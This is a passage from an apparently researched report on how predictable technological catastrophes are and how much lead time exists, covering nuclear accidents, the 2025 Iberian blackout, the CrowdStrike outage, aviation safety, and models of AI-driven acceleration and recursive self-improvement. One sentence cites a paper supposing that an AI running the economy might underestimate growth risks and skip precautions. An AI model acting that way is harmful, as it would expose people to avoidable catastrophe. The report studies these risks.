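With an exponent below 1, the average loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and about $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times as costly. Nobody knows the actual limit, and it can't be determined from 174 past accidents. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database.

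Extrapolating from smaller accidents may also underestimate the size of the largest ones. The four biggest releases of radiation (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) were much larger than the pattern of the other releases would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond some threshold a cascade of failures becomes uncontrollable. The evidence is thin, since the test covers 15 releases and gives a p-value of 0.04. The corresponding test on financial losses gives p-values around 0.1.

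Estimates of when the next disaster will come are just as imprecise. The 2015 paper gives a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2023), by the same researchers, uses a database enlarged to 216 events and gives a 50% chance every 60 to 150 years.

The nuclear industry mostly assesses risk with probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list failure scenarios and assign each a probability and a cost. Wheatley and colleagues argue that the method has badly underestimated the risk, partly because analysts overlook cascades. Its defenders reply that most analyses cover only normal operation and faults that start inside the plant, so critics are comparing them with an accident record they were never meant to predict. A later study, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attributes 95% of the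 risk to factors originating outside the system. If that is right, complexity inside the reactor explains less of the danger than Perrow's theory suggests. Neither study measures how many parts a reactor has or how strongly they depend on one another.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, and found that many interacting factors caused it.

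The mechanism involved voltage, which a grid has to keep within limits. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, so when they produced less they also absorbed less, regardless of the voltage. If the voltage rose too high, a plant disconnected to protect its equipment. The grid then lost that plant's absorption, which created a destabilising feedback in which the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

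The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give most of the times below. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports the drop in renewable output, and the trade site Digital Substation gives the time of total collapse.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The first significant swings in voltage appear |
| After 12:00 | Operators damp two oscillations by connecting lines and reducing the flow to France, which raises the voltage |
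| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing about 1,650 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

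The operators thus saw about two hours of unusual behaviour, but only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but only 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand, which took too long. Automatic systems designed for power shortages disconnected customers, but this couldn't stop the voltage from rising. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies sponsored, notes that disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse.

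Standard safety calculations gave no warning. Digital Substation reports that the grid passed the "N-1" test that morning, meaning it could have survived the loss of any single element. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), also says that every analysis showed the system meeting the legal security criteria, although it has an obvious interest in saying so. Red Eléctrica (2025) had earlier explained that its daily calculations assumed all plants would meet their obligations, but ENTSO-E found that some did not. The Granada transformer disconnected when the nearby transmission line was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below the Spanish limit of 435. Protective devices can measure voltage inside a plant or its local network, where it may be higher than on the lines that operators monitor.

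Albustami and Taha built a method that calculates those hidden voltages. In simulations, it flagged every event that would have made a second plant disconnect within the critical period. They designed it after the blackout, so it doesn't show that anyone would have foreseen it. But the results suggest that engineers can compute such a cascade once they know which connection to look at, which weakens the idea that such interactions are unpredictable in principle.

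People had warned about voltage problems in Spain before the blackout, which ENTSO-E calls the first of its kind. In January 2025, the Spanish energy regulator wrote that voltages had come close to the permitted maximum and at times exceeded it (Brussels Signal, *Spain ignored numerous warnings about blackouts due to renewables*, 2025). In February, Red Eléctrica's parent company told investors that renewable plants without the necessary technical capabilities could cause serious interruptions (Alfapress, *Power outage in Spain*). Control-room recordings include talk of a "very strong oscillation" on 31 January and a possible "tipping point" on 7 April (Catalan News, *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout*, 2026). According to EPRI, overvoltages had repeatedly disconnected plants and customers in Spain before the blackout.

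These warnings described roughly how a failure might happen, but none gave a date or described a collapse of the whole peninsula. They left about three months to act, which was too short to rewire a grid but perhaps long enough to arrange for more conventional plants to run on a sunny spring day. EPRI found that fewer plants able to control voltage were scheduled on 28 April than on any other day that year. The regulator later concluded that existing tools could have prevented the blackout, according to Ara's *Competition concludes that the major blackout of April 28 could have been avoided*.

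Complexity only partly explains the Spanish blackout, because the grid was also changing. Rules written for conventional plants had not been adapted to a large share of wind and solar power. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### Blackouts have frequencies but no dates

Researchers can predict the overall pattern of blackouts better than they can predict any single one. In 2004 Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and Bruce Poole examined 15 years of North American blackouts and found that their sizes had a power-law tail, the same general shape as nuclear losses. Very large blackouts are rare, but much more common than one would estimate by fitting a bell curve to the small ones. Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar confirmed the pattern in 2009 with data from 1984 to 2006. They found that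 large blackouts had not become less frequent over those years, and that blackouts were more common at peak hours, in late summer and in midwinter.

A utility can use such results to decide how much backup power its hospitals need, but not to predict when a particular blackout will happen.

Carreras and colleagues propose a cycle that would sustain the power law in blackout sizes. Growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits, a blackout prompts engineers to strengthen it, and demand then grows to use the new capacity. In their model, measures to prevent small blackouts can make large ones more likely, because the grid runs closer to its limits for longer. The data fit this account, but other mechanisms also produce power laws.

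### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs on Windows computers and detects attacks. More than 8 million machines crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

The fault was a small mismatch between a template for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike had introduced in February 2024, and the software on customers' machines. The template expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*. Tests and early uses missed the mismatch because they allowed any value in the 21st field, so the software never needed to read it. The July update was the first that required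 the missing value. The software tried to read memory beyond the end of its list of inputs, and because it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

The fault therefore lay dormant for about five months, then took effect almost at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed couldn't download the fix, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

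CrowdStrike's mismatch of 21 and 20 was a simple error that a test with a real value in the last field would have exposed. It lacked the subtle interaction of Perrow's accidents, although The Hacker News' *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause* (2024) quotes the company's description of a "confluence" of shortcomings, which sounds like one. It became a worldwide failure because millions of otherwise separate computers depended on the same file and received it at nearly the same time. This is the shared failure from the earlier calculation, in which adding more copies does not help.

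This type of failure had also happened before, in April 2010, when a faulty update from another security company, McAfee, disabled Windows XP computers around the world. The standard precaution is to send an update to a few machines and wait before sending it to the rest, which loosens the coupling between them. CrowdStrike introduced this precaution for such updates after its own failure.

| Accident | Time for people on the spot | Earlier warning of that type of failure |
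|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 2 hours 22 minutes with the valve open | About 18 months before |
| Iberian blackout | 2 hours of voltage swings, then 22 seconds | About 3 months before, possibly longer |
| CrowdStrike failure | Almost none once a machine loaded the file | 14 years before |

The people on site had between almost no time and about two hours to act, while institutions had months or years. Tight coupling affected the time available on site far more than the time available to institutions. This comparison is subject to hindsight bias, though, because investigators look for warnings after an accident, and nobody counts the similar warnings that came to nothing. Grid operators and software companies receive many such warnings, so the ones that preceded these accidents may have seemed less credible at the time than they do now.

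### Aviation became more complex and safer

Complexity alone does not seem to make failures harder to prevent. Flying has not become more dangerous since the 1960s, even though airliners have gained computers, sensors and millions of lines of software, and many more of them share the sky. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety* (2024), measured the risk as a passenger's chance of dying in an accident or attack on a randomly chosen flight.

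| Period | Passenger boardings per death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, or roughly 7% a year. Large differences between countries remain, and the measure gives a crash that kills everyone on board more weight than one that most people survive.

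This is good evidence against any simple link between the number of parts and danger, but weaker evidence against Perrow, who thinks systems become safer when operators learn from accidents and designers loosen the coupling. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year in large fleets of nearly identical aircraft. Investigators recover flight recorders, pilots report near misses, and regulators can order the same repair on every plane of a type. A crash also rarely spreads to other aircraft, so the worst case is more limited than it is for a reactor or a grid.

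The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX fit Perrow's theory better. The aircraft had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, and many pilots didn't know it existed. The first crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and the second killed 157 in March 2019. Between the crashes, the American aviation regulator estimated that an uncorrected fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, as a congressional committee revealed in December 2019. Although the first crash had exposed the hidden interaction and the estimate was alarming, the regulator let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Grounding them would have taken days, but the fix still wasn't ready when the second crash came, about four and a half months after the first.

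### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's test

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. These included air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers. Such organisations put safety ahead of other goals, use overlapping checks, train constantly, and learn from small errors. They also have an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and decentralised control. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations authority shifts to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe.

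Such organisations show that people can manage difficult systems well for decades. It is less clear whether others could copy them. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, which makes it hard to tell what caused the success. Navies can also spend far more on training than most companies. And carrier crews have slack that reactor operators lack during a meltdown, because they can send an approaching aircraft around for another attempt.

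The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the weapons had never caused an accidental war or nuclear explosion, and the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Finding normal accidents even there would support the theory.

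Scott Sagan found many near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin a wiring error made it give the signal to launch. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida, because someone had been running a training tape of such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon.

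Some of the dangers came from safeguards. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber in the air near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the base meant an attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar station, headquarters could have lost contact with both the base and the bomber at once, as it expected to in a Soviet strike.

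Sagan concluded that this history supported Perrow's theory more than its rival. He particularly doubted that the military learned from incidents, because commanders blamed individuals, kept incidents secret, or treated a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, since the Berkeley group had described how certain organisations succeed and had never promised that they always would. The absence of a nuclear war is consistent with either view, since the safeguards may have been good or the United States may have been lucky.

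### What frequent accidents can teach

A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening each year and has not happened in n years. Someone who wants 95% confidence can rule out only values of p for which such a record would have had less than a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or roughly p > 3/n

About 80 years without a nuclear war excludes, at 95% confidence, an annual risk above roughly 3.7%. That record is consistent with both a risk of 3% a year, which would make a war more likely than not within 25 years, and a risk of one in a million. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a war. Airlines operate around 100,000 flights a day, so they gather more observations in one day than there are years of written history.

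Frequent accidents reveal failure mechanisms that no designer listed, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and let engineers check whether a repair works. Regulators also learn from them which warnings deserve attention. This learning requires survivors and a system that stays similar enough for old lessons to apply. A global catastrophe could happen only once or a few times, so people would have to prevent it without having seen it.

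Near misses are the best available substitute for records of major accidents, and nuclear engineers collect them in large databases of accident precursors. They are most useful when large accidents develop in the same way as small ones. If Wheatley and colleagues are right that the worst releases of radiation follow a different pattern from smaller ones, many years of minor faults might not reveal how the worst accident would happen. Sagan's history also illustrates a practical difficulty. An organisation has to report its near misses before anyone can learn from them, and the most dangerous systems are often the most secret.

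## Models and arguments about acceleration and the time left to act

Accident records cover existing systems, but the time left to prevent a future catastrophe also depends on how quickly new technologies appear. Several writers argue that inventions arrive ever faster while governments and companies respond at about the same pace as before. If so, the time available to prevent a catastrophe will shrink until it is no longer than the time needed to respond.

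### The recombination argument

The economist Joseph Schumpeter described economic development as combining existing things in new ways. A smartphone, for example, combines a radio, a computer, a camera and a battery, each of which was once a new combination itself. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) turned this idea into a model, tested it on historical data from three domains, and found that new technologies came from combining existing ones.

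The argument for acceleration is that the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. If inventors realise a constant share of the possible combinations, dangerous inventions will also arrive faster, and a regulator who can examine 50 new technologies a year will fall further and further behind.

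Growth of this kind looks slow for a long time. Suppose that the number of technologies, M, grows in proportion to the number of possible pairs, which is roughly proportional to M². Then

dM/dt = kM², which gives M(t) = M₀/(1 − kM₀t)

With 100 technologies at the start and 1% growth in the first year, the formula gives 200 technologies after 50 years, 1,000 after 90 years, 10,000 after 99 years and an infinite number in year 100. If lawmakers needed five years to write a rule, the number of technologies would grow by about 5% in that time at the start, but would double between years 90 and 95. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) analyses a more elaborate model with the same pattern of growth, in which items become more complex as they become more numerous. Speed and complexity therefore rise together, and someone who found shorter lead times in such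 a world couldn't easily tell which was responsible.

Real growth cannot become infinite, so something must slow it down. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, found that the outcome depends on how many earlier technologies a new one requires and how quickly technologies age. If inventors stop building on technologies such as steam valves or punched cards after some typical number of years, the explosive growth never happens. The economist Martin Weitzman described another limit in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Possible combinations soon outnumber the people who could develop them, so growth comes to depend on how many ideas people can process. The number of possible inventions could then grow explosively without people developing dangerous ones any faster.

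Recombination might even lengthen lead time, because it narrows down where forecasters need to look. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats forecasting as predicting which existing technologies inventors will combine next. Patent classification codes record such combinations, and the paper's results suggest that traces of a combination appear in the language of patents before they appear in the codes. A regulator could use these traces as an early hint that two fields were converging. They wouldn't show whether the result was dangerous, though, and developers of secret weapons don't publish patents.

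### A century of progress in a decade

A more recent argument for acceleration concerns who does the inventing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They rely on four premises:

- Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year.
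- AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers who could do the same work, is growing at least 25-fold a year. Larger training runs and better algorithms make it about ten times cheaper each year to run a model of a given ability, and the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.
- Total AI research effort will probably match humanity's within two decades and will keep growing quickly afterwards.
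- More research effort produces faster progress, even though each advance is harder than the last.

To estimate how much effort a century in a decade would take, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the exponent of −2.4 reflects people tending to find the easy ideas first. Making progress ten times as fast for a decade would require research effort to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 600-fold.

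| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 4% | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | about 100% | at least 600-fold |
| AI after matching humans, conservative case | 5-fold | about 10 million-fold |
| AI after matching humans, aggressive case | 25-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative case assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. The gap is so large that the conclusion depends far less on the exact growth rates than on whether AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, and whether thinking can make up for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories, equipment and trials. They concede in a footnote that the case would no longer be clear if progress rose only in proportion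 to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

The estimate is also an average across fields. Mathematics and software could advance very fast while drug trials continued at their present pace. Lead times would then shrink most for dangers that someone can develop entirely on a computer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how acceleration would affect decisions by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Many institutions couldn't keep up because they have fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, perhaps partly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

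In the first section's hypothetical baseline case, lead time would fall from seven years to about eight months if the hazard and the warning both came ten times sooner. The preventive rule would still take five years unless institutions also changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help somewhat, but they think the speed of human thought and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They therefore recommend designing institutions for new problems before the acceleration begins.

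This argument is about speed, and its formula has no term for complexity. Even if it is right, it doesn't support the claim that complexity shortens lead time.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the group's estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

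This is strong evidence against the simplest recombination model. The number of possible combinations rose enormously over those 90 years, but progress didn't accelerate, even with many more people looking for useful ones. If the number of researchers stopped growing, as it might when populations shrink, progress would slow and lead times could lengthen.

This objection is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who took the exponents in their formula from Bloom and colleagues. With those exponents, each time the level of technology doubles, maintaining the same rate of progress requires about nine times as many researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that AI research effort would grow even faster than that. Bloom's data can't show whether it would, because they come from a period when nearly all researchers were human.

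These studies also measure the rate of progress in economic terms, usually as productivity. A cheaper way to make a pathogen would add nothing to productivity, so dangerous inventions could become more or less frequent without any change in the statistics.

### How slowly inventions spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slow change. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. They argue that AI will affect society mainly through adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change their habits, rules and equipment. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and workflows around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to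 take decades too, especially in uses where errors are dangerous.

Historical data show that such delays are common. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention. A working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy technologies, in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years and reported that lags have declined.

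An adoption lag measures time to harm only if the harm requires many users. Chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer only after industry had released large quantities, so slow adoption would have given scientists more time to discover the problem. A weapon needs only one user to cause harm, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. An adoption lag averaged over 166 countries would not show how short that interval was.

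The lags also exclude changes to technologies that people already use. Companies took years to install security software like CrowdStrike's, but a faulty update then reached millions of computers in little more than an hour. Similarly, a hospital might take years to reorganise its work around an AI system, but its supplier could replace the underlying model overnight.

A remedy such as a vaccine, a filter or a safer grid standard does little until enough countries adopt it, so a long adoption lag can lengthen response time as well as lead time. Shorter lags might therefore leave the margin unchanged, or widen it if the spread of remedies sped up more than the spread of hazards. Comin and Hobijn's averages don't separate hazards from remedies.

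### When work on a risk is most useful

Starting now is only partly the right response to the possibility that there may be little time later. Toby Ord (2014) explains why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He calls the main problem with early work nearsightedness, because people see a distant risk less clearly than a near one and are therefore more likely to address the wrong problem. For example, if a study done today has a 20% chance of addressing the mechanism that will eventually matter, and one done in 15 years has an 80% chance, the later study is worth four times as much.

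Ord sets several considerations against this. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is small. People who improve their skills early can use them for longer, and early recruits can recruit others. In the same example, if a researcher spends this year building a group that will have ten members in 15 years, a year of that group's work will be worth 40 times as much as a year of study today. Ord therefore recommended that people concerned with existential risk spend more of the following decade on setting direction, improving themselves and growing.

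He also considers serial depth, the number of steps that people have to complete one after another. If a remedy requires ten such steps of a year each, it takes ten years whether ten people or a thousand work on it, so more money can't reduce the minimum response time. Technological complexity could raise that minimum if parts depend on each other so strongly that engineers can't fix one before they understand another. Acceleration shortens the time available. Someone who put off the work because the risk seemed 20 years away would have too little time for the ten steps if it arrived in eight, however clearly they could see it by then.

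### Can faster growth make the world safer?

A shorter lead time doesn't necessarily increase the overall danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up all technology equally would usually make an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run.

Their simplest model assigns each level of technology a hazard rate δ, the chance per year of a catastrophe. The probability of surviving indefinitely is

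S = exp(−∫ δ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future years. Faster progress means fewer years at each level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range in which the hazard is 0.1% a year. If that takes 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5%. At twice the speed it takes 50 years, and the chance is about 4.9%. If humanity stopped halfway and stayed there, a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

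This works only if technology beyond the dangerous range is safer. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people who believe this have mostly asserted it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with a model in which technology itself always adds to the danger, but society can pay to reduce it:

consumption = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is again the level of technology, δ̄ is a constant, and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β how strongly sacrificing consumption reduces it. They assume that β is larger than α, so society could reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety.

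A poor society accepts more risk because it has urgent uses for extra income. As it gets richer, it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who described a similar rise and fall in inequality. Long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, which in their notation requires γ > 1. They use γ = 1.5, partly because empirical estimates support a value above 1.

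In their example, the hazard is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is 65%. Jumping ten years ahead at once would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several of the inputs for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

The result can reverse if danger comes from introducing technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, like a draw from Bostrom's urn, and faster progress changes only the date of the catastrophe. If ζ is above 1, several new technologies are more dangerous when introduced together than one after another, and acceleration raises the total risk unless policy compensates. Strong dependence between technologies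 is one plausible reason for a high ζ, but nobody has measured it.

Their planner also adjusts safety policy immediately to each new level of technology. A calculation with their parameters, covering the period when the hazard is falling, shows how much this assumption matters. It assumes instead that each policy suits the technology of some years earlier. The table gives the total risk of passing through the same range of technology, relative to a value of 1 for normal growth with no delay.

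| Delay in policy | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 1.6 | 12 |

Growing ten times as fast reduces the total risk if the delay in responding is shorter than about 11 years, and raises it if the delay is longer. The 11-year figure depends on the model's assumptions, but response time alone can determine whether acceleration is safer or more dangerous in this model.

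The 2025 version of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though growth could still be too fast. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI running the economy might underestimate the risk from growth and fail to take precautions if developers fixed its values before anyone realised that growth was creating danger.

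### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that AI would produce accelerating progress by improving its own software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. Progress would accelerate without more people or computers only if

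(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. In their data, a gain of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by one point. They take the return to research as 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The loop would therefore sustain itself if one more point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

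They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. To reach the threshold over the same range, AI would have had to make engineers roughly ten times as productive.

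The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and no other change, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current value.

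The laboratories' own figures all point upwards, but none of them measures the feedback directly:

| Company's figure, as Cunningham and colleagues report it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff merged about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't the same as more progress |
| Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | Anthropic assessed its own model |
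| The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, as the company reported in July 2026 | It measures use, not results, and may have started from very little |

Even a strong effect could fade. Suppose training has two steps, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total computation by 45%, and no improvement to that step can reduce the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also note that better algorithms have often needed more computing power to produce gains, and that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

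Acceleration might also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at software, mathematics and other tasks whose answers are easy to check while most of the economy changes slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives would give this answer if adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but they would give the same answer if AI research were accelerating inside a few laboratories. A government that relied on economic statistics for warning could therefore lose much of its lead time before the statistics changed.

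## Statistics of technology trends: how forecast errors grow

Models of acceleration mostly treat technology as a single quantity. Researchers can test predictability more directly with records of individual technologies, by checking how wrong a simple forecast would have been and whether fast-moving technologies are harder to forecast than slow ones.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from milk and beer to transistors and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model generalises Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It assumes that the cost of a technology falls at a constant average rate, with random shocks along the way:

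y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if the cost is falling) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A change of one log unit multiplies or divides the cost by about 2.7.

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift, a model in which shocks last. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20% this year, the model raises the expected price in every later year by 20% too. The more common method, fitting a straight line through the logarithms of past prices, assumes that the price soon returns to the line, so it makes forecasts for distant years look much more reliable than they are.

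To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and extend that average τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of the forecast but shrinks with more data. The fraction in front is there because the forecaster also has to estimate K.

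They tested the formula by making forecasts from past years, each using only six years of data (m = 5), and comparing them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs, so that a good year tends to follow another good year. With one extra parameter for these runs, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon.

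Farmer and Lafond chose the parameter to fit the errors, which makes that match less impressive. When they estimated it directly from the cost data, they got 0.25 instead of 0.63. They also picked the 53 improving technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. Still, a single extra parameter was enough to fit the errors at 20 horizons for a very mixed set of products.

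The errors also showed little sign of the heavy tails that make nuclear losses and blackouts so hard to predict, and very large misses were about as rare as the model implied. The errors did not grow exponentially, as they do in a chaotic system, where better measurement extends the range of a forecast only slightly. According to the formula, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is 7.7 times K with six years of data, 4.1 times K with 21 years, and 3.2 times K with unlimited data. Much of the difficulty of forecasting a new technology therefore comes from its short record, however many parts it has.

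Farmer and Lafond had 34 years of solar panel prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year. They forecast that prices would probably keep falling, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Few other forecasting methods have been tested this way. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolate technology trends and read 327 in full. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and also checked their forecasts against data they had held back.

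### Faster technologies are noisier

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve unevenly. Across their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

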